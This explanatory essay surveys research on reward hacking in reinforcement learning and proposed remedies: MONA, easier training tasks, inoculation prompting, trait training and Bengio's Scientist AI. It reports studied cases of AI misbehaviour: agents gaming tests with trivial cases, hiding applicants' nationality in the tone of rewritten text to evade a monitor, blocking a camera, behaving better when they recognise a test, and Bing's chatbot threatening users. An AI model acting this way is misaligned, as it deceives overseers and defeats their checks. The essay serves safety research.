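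In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 human judgments of individual steps and trained a reward model on them. When this model chose among many attempts at a problem, it picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers. This is evidence about selecting solutions, though, because the team did not use the reward model's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions.

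Human labels are expensive, so later teams automated them. To score a step, a program has the model finish the solution several times from that point and counts how many attempts reach the right answer. If six out of eight do, the step scores 0.75. But that score measures where the step leads, so training on it rewards results again. (DeepSeek tried process rewards on the way to R1 and dropped them.)

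Even with a judge who looks only at the step, ordinary RL passes credit back from later steps to earlier ones, as *DeepSeekMath* did.

### One step at a time

A team at Google DeepMind tried to close that gap. The method of Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary RL trains a model to choose, in situation s_i, the action

$$a_i = \arg\max_a \left( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j) \Big] \right)$$

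where r is the reward, T is the last step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces everything after the first term:

$$a_i = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action leads to. The model can still learn long plans, but only from the overseer's forecasts, not from finding out which actions worked.

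Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes code to pass them. Thorough tests and easy tests both score 0.9 for correctness, but the agent's code will pass only 60% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. With no discounting (γ = 1), ordinary RL credits the first step with 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 for thorough tests and 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 for easy ones, so training favours easy tests. MONA credits the step with 0.9 either way. If the overseer also approves of tests that cover the problem well, thorough tests earn more credit.

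Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent has a "control incentive" over something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. They also prove that an agent trained with ordinary RL has this incentive over every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has it only over the current ones. Those include the approval, so a MONA agent still has an incentive to make an action sound more promising than it is.

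### Tests, loans and a camera

The team built three settings in which cheating takes at least two steps. In each, they trained agents both ways on the same scores and changed only how many earlier steps received credit for a score.

The example of tests and code comes from their programming setting. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests, which another language model scored for correctness, and its code then earned reward according to how many of those tests it passed. Over ten training runs, ordinary RL led the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same expected output. The reward rose, but the code did badly on hidden, high-quality tests. The MONA agents earned less reward but did better on the hidden tests. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers had told it to act as a "bad programmer" to give RL something to improve. They think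 this affected what the model explored.

In the loan setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the researchers' synthetic data, the applicant's cash flow pointed to the right decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. Agents trained with ordinary RL scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, while their monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. They had hidden the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. Given the same income and expenses, they praised a Welsh applicant's low debt ratio but expressed concern about how little money an English applicant had left over. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary agents' performance dropped sharply. The MONA agents scored about as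 well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and the swap did not affect their performance.

An accident in one experiment showed that rewarding the final decision is enough to produce hidden reasoning, even without a monitor's penalty to avoid. The team got a sign wrong and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it. The model still encoded the information in the tone, probably because it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

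The camera setting is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. An agent that pushes one box in after ten moves scores 0.90. An agent that spends thirty moves blocking the camera and then pushing in both boxes scores 1.70. Agents with a long planning horizon learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't. However, the MONA agent was a table of values, not a language model, and the researchers calculated the approval it received from a strategy that already behaved as intended. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

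The benefit in the loan setting is easily lost. When the team replaced the language model's approval with the result of a frozen copy of the decision-maker finishing each application, the hidden encoding of nationality returned. This happened even though each step still got credit only for itself. The automatic labels for mathematics have the same defect, because they also score a step by continuing from it and checking the result.

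### What the overseer can't recognise

MONA can't teach a strategy whose value the overseer doesn't see. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol partly through move 37 of the second game, which looked like a blunder to top players. A MONA agent would probably never have learned that move, because the experts would have disapproved. The agent could still go beyond what people can do themselves, since judging a plan is often easier than coming up with one.

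How much a MONA agent can learn depends on how the overseer makes the forecast. In the safest version, overseers approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. They could instead forecast how useful the action will be to an agent that continues in its own way, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the right approach in most cases. A prediction market would forecast further ahead than one overseer, but in the loan setting its traders might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high score and bid up the approval.

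MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as flattering the user or writing code that returns the expected output of each test. This matters a great deal for reasoning models because Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent gets a reward or the environment responds, so a mathematical solution is one step even if it is ten thousand tokens long. R1-Zero's training on mathematics had no later steps to ignore, so MONA would have left it unchanged. To affect the habits a model forms within a chain of thought, a developer would have to split the chain into pieces and find a judge for each.

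MONA has more potential for training agents, where RL seems to teach persistence over many turns. MONA would reinforce recovering from a mistake only when the overseer could see that the recovery was promising. Its language-model experiments lasted only two steps, so they provide little evidence about tasks that take hundreds.

In January 2025 the team thought MONA was probably unnecessary for current systems, because developers could still notice and patch most cheating. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures. After the Hugging Face break-in, more developers may belong in that group.

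MONA reduces goal-seeking in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because training no longer rewards an action for the later states it actually causes. Some goal-seeking remains, because the overseer's forecasts still steer the agent towards a future, though one that a person has judged to be good. A model can also acquire goals in pretraining, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a model might pursue cheats that MONA never rewarded.

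### Easier tasks

1a3orn suggested that desperation on nearly impossible tasks teaches models to cheat. If so, developers could train on tasks that a model solves about one time in four instead of one time in 64. Wong and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems. They left a loophole that let the model replace the function that ran the tests. They made three training sets of equal size, on which the model initially solved 20%, 38% and 49% of the problems, and trained on each set ten times.

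Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in all ten runs on the hard set and in six of ten on the easy set. A difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Cheating also began about 70 steps later on the easy set, and the models trained on it scored about 4 points higher on the same hard test problems. Doubling the easy runs to 800 steps changed little, so the easier tasks did more than delay the cheating, though 800 steps is still far fewer than the 10,400 used to train R1-Zero.

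Easier problems may reduce cheating for reasons that have nothing to do with desperation. Wong and colleagues suggest that these problems produce more correct answers, which compete with the cheat for reward. GRPO's arithmetic is consistent with this. If a cheat is the only success in a group of 16 attempts, it gets a weight of √15, or about +3.87. If eight honest attempts also succeed, its weight is √(7/9), or about +0.88. The push towards cheating is then less than a quarter as strong, whatever the model's internal state.

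The results are less favorable to the proposal as critics have stated it. The "hard" set started at a success rate of 20%, close to the suggested one in four, and the model ended up cheating in every run on it. In another setting, where the model wrote biographies and could score well by making up facts, easier tasks slightly weakened one of the monitors. All of these results come from one small model that wrote no chain of thought.

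The order of the tasks also affects when cheating begins. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, built a simulator that learns from a few small RL runs and predicts when cheating will take over in a larger one. They used it to compare orders of the same tasks and found some that let training continue 96.6% longer before cheating began.

The main objection to easier tasks is that a model learns most at the edge of its ability. Suppose an easy task teaches a tenth as much skill as a hard one. A developer would then need ten times as many tasks to reach the same level, so switching to easy tasks would reduce goal-seeking overall only if each one taught less than a tenth as much of it. Nobody has measured how much goal-seeking an easy task teaches compared with a hard one.

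Another option is to change the model's internal state directly. As described earlier, subtracting "task badness" from Qwen's activity reduced cheating. But when Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted more of it, the model stopped detecting its own failures and treated failing tests as passing.

Training on easier tasks makes a model less likely to find a way to cheat, and reinforces cheating less if it does. But it doesn't change what earns reward, so a model that works out how to satisfy the grader is still rewarded for doing so.

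### Permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompt, not the tasks or the reward. During training, the developer adds an instruction that permits or requests the exploit, then removes it before release. In Anthropic's November 2025 study, a model trained this way still cheated but did not go on to engage in sabotage or other misbehaviour.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the effect as a change in what triggers the bad behaviour. The model learns to associate cheating with an unusual instruction that it won't meet in use, instead of with ordinary work. Supporters see a further advantage over penalties. Many motives lead to the same high-scoring action, and all of them earn the same reward. A penalty blocks the model's way to a high score and so gives it an obstacle to get around, while a prompt that changes what the action means leaves the score within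 reach.

The separation can be remarkably clean. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time when the training instruction was present, and almost never once the researchers removed it. Habits learned without such an instruction can spread much further. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model that trained under a plain "programmer" prompt went on to cheat in 49.8% of its responses under that prompt, and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. (The researchers suppressed this with a regulariser, an extra term that restrains how training changes the model, and didn't have to detect the cheats or alter the reward.)

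Anthropic has used inoculation prompting on released models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the method only partly protects against reward hacking in RL. Instructions similar in form to the training prompt can trigger the misbehaviour, even if they mean the opposite. Part of the benefit may also come from using a fixed prompt, whatever it says. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes adding clean examples without the permission, so that fewer prompts trigger the behaviour and the model keeps the traits the developer wants.

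The permission seems to work only if it is present during training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to teach it in advance, with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being a well-behaved AI. The researchers then trained the model on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, and it still became misaligned in other ways.

Inoculation redirects goal-seeking without reducing it. In *Countdown-Code* the models practised cheating throughout training, and inoculation changed the situation in which they would cheat again. The method also can't help with exploits that developers have not thought to permit, unless the permission is very general. And a model that acts on its beliefs about graders could take the permission as information about what this grader rewards, then look for clues about what the next one rewards.

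### Rewarding good character

OpenAI has tried using RL to strengthen good behaviour directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic synthetic conversations, each designed to test one trait under pressure. The traits included honesty, openness to correction, fairness and concern for human welfare, and the conversations covered subjects such as health, law and engineering. In one kind of scenario, the model has to admit uncertainty instead of overstating a scientific conclusion.

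The team mixed a small amount of this data into an otherwise standard RL run and compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and amount of RL compute. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations not used in its training, including tests of deception and reward hacking. This is a rough guide to the size of the effect, because it counts a tiny gain the same as a large one and many of the evaluations measure related things.

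The gains also extended to subjects left out of training. A model trained only on the health conversations showed less reward hacking and deception, and one trained without the health or science conversations improved on health evaluations. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, for example on bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave generally.

The trait-trained model was also harder to corrupt. Prompting it to play a harmful character lowered its scores less than the baseline's, while prompting for helpful health answers worked equally well on both. When the researchers fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, its behaviour outside medicine worsened far less than a comparison model's. But the comparison model had received no RL, so the resistance might come from RL in general rather than from the trait training, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge.

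### Good behaviour while someone is grading

A more basic objection to trait training is that it also uses a grader. A model that had learned only that graders reward honesty would give honest answers in the trait conversations, in both health and law, and on most independent evaluations, as long as it thought its answers were being scored. It would also have a reason to refuse a harmful role. So the broad gains that Jagadeesh and colleagues report could come from either a better character or a better model of the grader. The late o3 checkpoint shows that the second can happen, because its honesty depended on what it thought the grader would reward. Giving trait-trained models the same opposed beliefs would help distinguish the two explanations.

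In earlier work, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about written safety rules before acting, and deceptive behaviour fell from around 13% to 0.4%. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition made them behave better. Some of the improvement was therefore specific to tests.

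The same doubt applies to recent progress against cheating. *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME, reported that a new study had found a promising way to discourage cheating by changing how models are trained. A month later, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A lower rate of cheating in tests is worth having, but it isn't enough on its own to establish what a model does when it expects no one to check. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reads the transcripts of its published capability evaluations by hand to look for cheating, and warns that more capable models could try harder to conceal it.

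There is some reason to think that models are not just faking the improvements. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that today's models try to appear successful, mostly because of a jumble of motives that worked in training rather than one coherent aim. If that is right, a model has no single hidden goal to protect, and developers can weaken its bad habits one at a time. But the o3 result suggests that more RL could make these motives more coherent.

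Baum proposes a demanding standard for any of these methods: more training should make a system safer. MONA comes closest to meeting it for cheats that take several steps, because further training gives the model no reason to set them up. Inoculation, trait training and easier tasks fall short because they still reward violations that nobody detects.

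## How would Bengio's Scientist AI be trained?

Bengio proposes to do without RL, which MONA, inoculation prompting and easier tasks all keep in modified form. The Scientist AI would estimate how probable statements are, and its developers would never score an answer by its effects. In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues predicted that more computing power would make such a system more accurate and safer, which is close to the standard Baum sets. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build it, is still developing the parts, so most of the design has not been built.

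### From two parts to one Predictor

The 2025 proposal had two main parts. A world model would generate theories about what causes what, and an inference machine would use them to answer questions. The world model would produce each theory T in proportion to its posterior probability, which combines how simple the theory is with how well it explains the data D:

$$P(T \mid D) \;\propto\; 2^{-\ell(T)}\, P(D \mid T)$$

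Here ℓ(T) is the length of the theory in bits. A theory ten bits longer than another must make the data 1,024 times as probable to have the same posterior probability.

The inference machine would learn largely from examples simulated from these theories. The reasoning was that describing how something works usually takes far less information than answering questions about it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing Go well takes a large neural network. Real data would be needed only to identify the right theories, and computing power could then be used to simulate examples and train the machine on them.

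By the end of that year, the proposal put more emphasis on the training text. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) describes a "truthification pipeline" that separates verified facts from things people said. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this step contextualization. It also replaces the earlier design's two parts with a single Predictor, which gives probabilities to both explanations and answers, and an Explainer, which suggests the explanations. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), calls the Predictor the estimator and the Explainer the generator.

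| | February 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main parts | World model and inference machine | Predictor and Explainer |
| Main source of training examples | Simulations from the world model | A fixed set of labelled facts and claims |
| Answers that could affect events | Ask about a world where the answer has no effect | Ask what would follow if the system released the answer |
| Protection against acquiring goals | A fixed objective and no contact with the outside world | A formal condition, consequence invariance |

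### Rewriting the training text

Developers would start with the text they already use to train language models. A step called contextualization would then turn each piece into one of two kinds of record. Most would become communication acts, which record that a particular source made a statement, and when and where it was published. The rest would become factual observations, which record direct measurements, program outputs or proven statements.

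Suppose the data include four reports about a new flu drug. After contextualization they might read:

1. The manufacturer's press release stated in March: the drug shortens flu.
2. A newspaper stated the next day: the drug shortens flu.
3. A hospital team's paper stated in June: the drug shortens flu.
4. A university team's paper stated in July: the drug does not shorten flu.

The claims contradict each other, but all four records are true because each source did make its claim. With no source attached, the sentence "the drug shortens flu" is a hypothesis, and the system has to work out its probability. The 2026 design uses factual wording only for such hypotheses and for factual observations.

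An ordinary language model learns from the claims themselves, so if someone flooded the internet with pages saying the Earth is flat, a model trained on them would tend to repeat that claim. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that with contextualization, each new page would only add information about the people who make the claim. The same step is meant to stop the system from copying human aims. "Hello!" becomes a record that somebody said hello, and a plea to be kept alive would become a record that somebody made that plea. Text on a web page telling the system to ignore its instructions would likewise be only a record of what the page contained.

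Bengio and colleagues have so far listed requirements for contextualization, but they say they provide no completed algorithm for it. The hard part is deciding what counts as a fact. In the 2025 talk, Bengio classed claims in scientific papers as things people say. The 2026 paper treats theories the same way but counts observations from medical studies as facts. A table of patients' recovery times could be either, since a reader has only the researchers' word for it. If the pipeline labelled a fabricated table as fact, the Predictor would learn from it as though it were true. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and suggest data-quality checks and more frequent refusals to answer.

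### How a hypothesis gets its probability

The Predictor takes a statement y and a context x and returns a number Q(y | x). Training pushes this number towards the Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where D_n is the fixed set of n records and P_0 is the prior, the probabilities before any of the records come in. The prior is supposed to favour simple causal models and nothing else. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because only the prior and the data determine it. It can still be wrong if the data are poor.

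In the flu drug example, suppose that one in five drugs at this stage is effective and that the sources behave as shown in the table. The figures are invented.

| Record | Chance of this report if the drug works | Chance if it doesn't | Probability that the drug works, after this report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 20% |
| Manufacturer claims it works | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Newspaper repeats the press release | 50% | 50% | 27% |
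| Hospital team claims it works | 70% | 10% | 72% |
| University team claims it doesn't | 30% | 80% | 50% |

Each report multiplies the odds by the ratio of its two chances. The odds start at 1 to 4, or 0.25, and end at 0.25 × 1.5 × 1 × 7 × 0.375 = 0.98, a probability of about 50%. The calculation treats no source as certain. The manufacturer's claim has little effect on the odds because manufacturers often say such things about drugs that don't work, and a thousand newspapers copying the press release would not change the odds any further.

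The Predictor would have to learn from the rest of the data how reliable each kind of source is, because it would not be given these figures. This is why the records include names and dates.

In medicine, history and politics, nearly all the evidence consists of claims, so the Predictor would rarely have a confirmed answer to learn from. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a rule that whenever a record reports that someone claimed X, the explanation must include whether X is true. The Predictor must then assign a probability to "the drug shortens flu" each time it explains one of the four reports, and training adjusts that probability according to how well the whole explanation fits.

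The authors expect training to favor the truth because it is an economical explanation. A single fact about the drug can account for reports in many countries and languages, whereas an explanation based only on what each source tends to say needs a separate account of each source. They say developers should test this assumption. Bengio has acknowledged that the meaning of these unobserved statements might drift. For instance, "the drug works" could come to mean "experts say that the drug works", which would fit most records almost as well but give wrong answers where experts are mistaken. One test is to ask about the same claim in both wordings, in paraphrase and in translation, and look for inconsistent answers.

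### Explanations without a reward for the answer

Where a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, the Scientist AI would have the Explainer and the Predictor work through a hard question together:

1. The Explainer proposes statements that bear on the question, such as "the university team gave the drug too late to help".
2. The Predictor estimates how probable each one is, and the system draws true or false accordingly.
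3. The Predictor estimates the answer given those values.
4. The system repeats this several times and averages the results.

With K repetitions, the estimate is

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(y \mid x, z_k)$$

where z_k is the k-th set of statements with their sampled truth values.

Suppose university teams give such drugs too late in 25% of trials. A trial of a working drug finds no benefit 90% of the time if the drug is given late and 10% of the time if it is given on time, which together make the 30% in the table. After all four reports, the probability that this trial was late rises from 25% to about 50%. The probability that the drug works is 75% if the trial was late and 25% if it wasn't, so the average is 50%, the same as before.

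If the Predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent, the two results would agree, because averaging over an extra statement can't change the total. Real networks are not perfectly consistent, so the extra steps can help. Bengio and colleagues compare these steps to a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a network's first guess does. A person can also check the steps.

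In GRPO, every token of a chain of thought gets credit for the final answer. In the Scientist AI's training, each step is a statement with its own probability, so a false step should get a low probability even if it leads to a welcome conclusion. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that only the estimator has to be neutral, and that the generator can produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the estimator evaluates them fairly. They compare this to proof systems in which a limited but trusted verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover.

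That comparison is strongest when the verifier makes no mistakes. An inconsistent Predictor could give different answers depending on which statements the Explainer raised, so a biased Explainer might still influence the result. The 2026 paper argues that training would penalise this inconsistency, but it doesn't give a procedure for training the Explainer.

### Sampling explanations in proportion to their weight

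The 2025 proposal did suggest a procedure. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are a method from Bengio's group for training a network to produce objects in proportion to a score:

$$P(z) = \frac{R(z)}{\sum_{z'} R(z')}$$

If the score R of an explanation is its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data, the network samples explanations from the posterior.

Suppose three explanations of the conflicting flu trials have scores of 5, 3 and 2. A network trained to maximise the score learns to give the first one every time. A GFlowNet learns to give them in proportion to their scores, so 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and is penalised if it gives the first one more often. This matters for safety if, for example, only the second explanation implies that the drug harms older patients. The maximiser would then report no danger, while the GFlowNet's samples would imply a 30% chance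 of harm.

GFlowNets are closely related to RL, because each update depends on the scores of the network's own attempts. The best policy under RL with a KL penalty, described earlier, is proportional to p(x)e^{r(x)/β}. If p assigns every explanation the same probability, r is the logarithm of R and β is 1, that policy is exactly the GFlowNet's target. A Scientist AI trained this way would therefore not be "without RL" in the strictest sense, but it would be in the sense that matters most to Bengio, since the score measures how well an explanation fits a fixed set of data, not what happens when somebody reads it.

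Researchers have used GFlowNets to generate small causal models, and to fine-tune language models so that they sample chains of thought roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had shown how to scale these methods to theories as complex as a frontier system would need. If a GFlowNet never generates one of the good explanations, it will also be too confident in the others. The proposal compares training to finding every mountain on Earth with only an altimeter. Developers could partly address this problem by making sure the system considers every theory that scientists have already published.

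The 2026 paper requires only that the training objective reach zero if and only if the Predictor matches the posterior, and it doesn't commit to GFlowNets.

### Which training signals the design forbids

A training process has consequence invariance if it never selects a model for the effects its outputs have once deployed. The 2026 paper applies this rule to the training objective, the parameter updates and the choice of which saved version to keep. None of these may favour a Predictor because of the real, predicted or desired consequences of releasing its answers.

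This rules out RLHF, which rewards an answer for its effect on a rater, and training an agent on the results of its own actions. It also rules out some practices that look harmless, such as keeping whichever version made the best forecasts after release, because a version can score well by making events match its forecasts. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the extreme case of a system with the goal of staying accurate forever, which could lie now to get more computing power, or cause a disaster that left a simpler world to predict. The training can't use anticipated feedback either, so it can't reward a Predictor for its expected future accuracy.

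The Predictor can still predict the consequences of its answers. Suppose a health agency asks how many people would stop taking their usual medicine if it published the 50% estimate for the flu drug. Training can penalise the Predictor if its answer differs from the posterior, but can't reward or penalise it based on whether people actually stop. If the agency later records what happened, developers can add that record to the data for a new training run, but not to the current one.

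The paper suggests one way to keep the two kinds of signal apart, which is to split the objective:

$$J(Q) = J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}};\, D_n) + J_{\text{future}}\big(Q_{\text{future}};\, \text{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})\big)$$

The first term fits the Predictor's account of the past to the data. The second uses that account to predict the future. The stop-gradient operator, sg, prevents the second term from changing the account of the past, so training can't favor a belief because of the future it leads to.

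There is also a formal definition, based on symmetry. Consider any way σ of rearranging possible futures that leaves the past alone and keeps every prior probability the same. Swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss after training is a simple example. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such rearrangement,

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

A training process is consequence-invariant if rearranging the futures before an update gives the same result as rearranging them afterwards. A process that favoured Predictors for making the coin land heads would break this rule, because it would treat heads and tails differently.

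The paper illustrates this with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. The published probability of a move to the right becomes the true probability, within limits of 1/4 and 3/4. A Predictor could steer the marker to position 5 by publishing 3/4 whenever the marker is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above. But swapping left and right is an allowed rearrangement, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy

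$$Q(\text{right} \mid z) = 1 - Q(\text{right} \mid -z)$$

If it publishes 3/4 at position −3, it has to publish 1/4 at position 3, which pushes the marker away from 5. It could still steer the marker towards 0, because 0 is equally far from both positions. The protection therefore covers only outcomes that have an equally probable mirror image, and the paper does not analyse how many real dangers have one.

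The exact posterior meets this definition, but a partly trained network won't, because its ordinary errors are asymmetric. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask for symmetry only in the training process, and they say outsiders would find that symmetry hard to verify from a system's behaviour. They leave for future work exactly how the definition relates to the rule and whether the split objective satisfies the definition.

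### Deciding what to release

The Predictor only produces numbers. Ordinary code around it, the scaffold, decides what to do with them, using rules that people can read and audit. One of these rules is the guardrail. Before releasing an answer q, the scaffold asks the same Predictor how probable some harm H would be if the system released q, and how probable if it stayed silent. It then computes

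$$\Delta = \text{logit}\, Q(H \mid \text{release } q) - \text{logit}\, Q(H \mid \text{stay silent}), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and withholds the answer if Δ is at least a threshold α.

Suppose H is that patients die because they gave up an established medicine for the flu drug. If the Predictor puts the probability of H at 0.3% with the answer released and 0.1% without it, Δ is 1.10. With α at 0.5, the system would withhold the answer. Because the rule uses log-odds, a rise from one in a million to three in a million counts almost exactly as much as the rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, unless the developers set a floor below which all probabilities count as equal. Bengio leaves the choice of harms and thresholds to society because it is a value judgment.

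People can state the harm in ordinary language. If their description has several plausible readings and the answer would be dangerous under one of them, that reading raises the estimated risk. The rule also depends on the assumption that not answering is safe. If the flu drug does work, withholding the evidence could lead to deaths, and the paper says such cases need separate analysis.

Some answers change the thing they predict. Suppose someone asks whether pharmacies will run out of the drug this winter. A published forecast of 80% might cause enough hoarding to make 80% correct, while a forecast of 20% might keep people calm and also be correct. The scaffold looks for a value that remains right after release,

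$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \text{ release } q\big)$$

and here it finds two. A predictor free to choose between them would have some control over events. In this design the scaffold chooses by a published rule, such as picking the forecast with the lower risk of harm. This requires the Predictor to judge correctly what would follow from an answer that it might never give, and Fornasiere and colleagues call that an open problem.

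### Turning the Predictor into an agent

Bengio used to present the Scientist AI mainly as an alternative to agents. In the May 2026 interview, he said he could have explained it better, and that the step after the guardrail is a capable agent built from the same Predictor. The scaffold would query the Predictor for the probability that each possible action would achieve the user's goal without causing harm, and would act on the answers.

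Designing experiments is a simple case that the 2025 proposal already included. The system would favour experiments with a high information gain, which is how much the result is expected to reduce uncertainty. If the probability that the flu drug works is 50%, the uncertainty is one bit. A new trial that gives the drug early and reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time would remove about 0.53 bits on average, while another newspaper article copied from the press release would remove none.

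The Predictor would learn practical skills, such as using a website, from recordings of other agents' actions and the results. Many of those agents would presumably have been trained with RL, but the recordings would teach the Predictor what follows from an action without training it to act as those agents did. Letting it learn from the results of its own actions would break consequence invariance, as the 2026 paper points out.

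Like LeCun's planner, the resulting agent would pursue a goal that people could read, in this case in the request and the scaffold. It would also share the planner's weakness, which is that a strong search tends to find actions whose scores are wrong. Bengio himself pointed out that an agent trained separately from its guardrail could find plans that the guardrail mistakenly approves, as happens with jailbreaks.

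His solution is for the network to estimate how far to trust its own answers, and for the system to reject any plan whose risk it can't judge reliably. Developers would also train the agent and the guardrail together as one network, and avoid optimising the agent in areas where the guardrail is uncertain. Bengio said the resulting agent would have the same kind of mathematical guarantee as the Predictor, that its chance of achieving a harmful and difficult goal is extremely small. The paper that followed has a safety theorem only for the Predictor and puts agents outside its scope. The proposal for agents is therefore a research plan, and its hardest requirement is estimating uncertainty accurately for unusual plans, the kind a strong search will find.

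### Starting from scratch or from an existing model

The 2026 paper specifies what a finished training method must achieve but leaves much of the method to be invented. It does not choose an objective, provide a procedure for measuring the error that comes from limited computing power, or give a rule for combining many small acceptable risks into one acceptable total. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the existing tools for training large networks would carry over and that only the objective and the data processing would change, but neither of those two parts is completely specified.

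The mathematical results assume that training starts from a random network. A full-scale Scientist AI trained that way would not inherit goals from an earlier model, but it would cost about as much to train as a frontier language model. LawZero therefore plans to start with small models and fine-tuned versions of existing models. The fine-tuned versions would lose the guarantees, and most of the capable models available for fine-tuning have already been trained with RL. Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that the fine-tuning would teach the model to predict past events from information available before they happened, without using RL.

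## Would a system trained only to predict be free of goals?

A system trained only to predict would probably not be free of goals if it learned by imitating ordinary text, because people wrote that text while pursuing their own goals. Bengio and his co-authors designed the Scientist AI to learn from such text without copying the goals in it, and they argue mathematically that training would very rarely produce a dangerous predictor. Their argument depends on how often a network's errors share a cause, which nobody has measured.

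### What the Bing chatbot copied

In February 2023 Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot, Sydney, to a limited group of users. The chatbot argued with them and sometimes threatened them, and Byrnes uses it as an example of misbehaviour without RL. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a conversation in which Bing first gave the date correctly, as 12 February 2023. When the user said that a film was already out, Bing insisted that the year was 2022 and told the user to wait ten months.

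Byrnes is probably right about the training, but the evidence is indirect. In the comments on *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, the writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had fine-tuned an early GPT-4 on sample dialogues and skipped RLHF. At the launch, Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering, described the training, and Gwern took her description to mean purely supervised learning. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed "more training", though the passages Gwern quotes don't specify what kind. Gwern later added that others had confirmed the theory. Some commenters suggested other explanations, such as RLHF towards a different personality, or a hidden prompt that told Bing to resist manipulation.

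If Gwern is right, a model can write hostile, self-protective text without RL. It is less clear whether Bing had goals. One commenter pointed out that a model can write "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" without planning anything, and that better evidence of goals would be text optimised to cause harm. Another replied that a model with internet access would choose its next action after reading its own threat, so even imitated hostility could do damage.

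Someone also proposed a test in which a user tells Bing that seeing a certain actor's name would put their life in danger, then provokes it. A commenter who tried this in about five conversations found that Bing got annoyed and usually ended the chat, but never wrote the name. That looks more like an imitation of an angry person than an attempt to hurt someone, though so few conversations are weak evidence.

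In 2022, Anthropic tested models more systematically by asking them to choose between answers. According to the same comments, its models with 22 and 52 billion parameters chose the self-preserving answer about 60% of the time before any RL, compared with 50% by chance. The largest also repeated the user's opinions about 75% of the time. A commenter who looked for this flattery in OpenAI's models found it in some of the fine-tuned models but none of the base models. These are weak leanings in what models say while playing an assistant, and they don't show what a base model would do with tools.

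### Asking for the words of a dangerous AI

A predictor with no goals could still produce dangerous text by predicting what a dangerous author would write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of what appears on the internet. On this view, the model takes the prompt as text that has appeared there, infers what circumstances could have produced it, and then predicts what comes next. Those circumstances may include an AI author, even if no AI wrote any of the training text.

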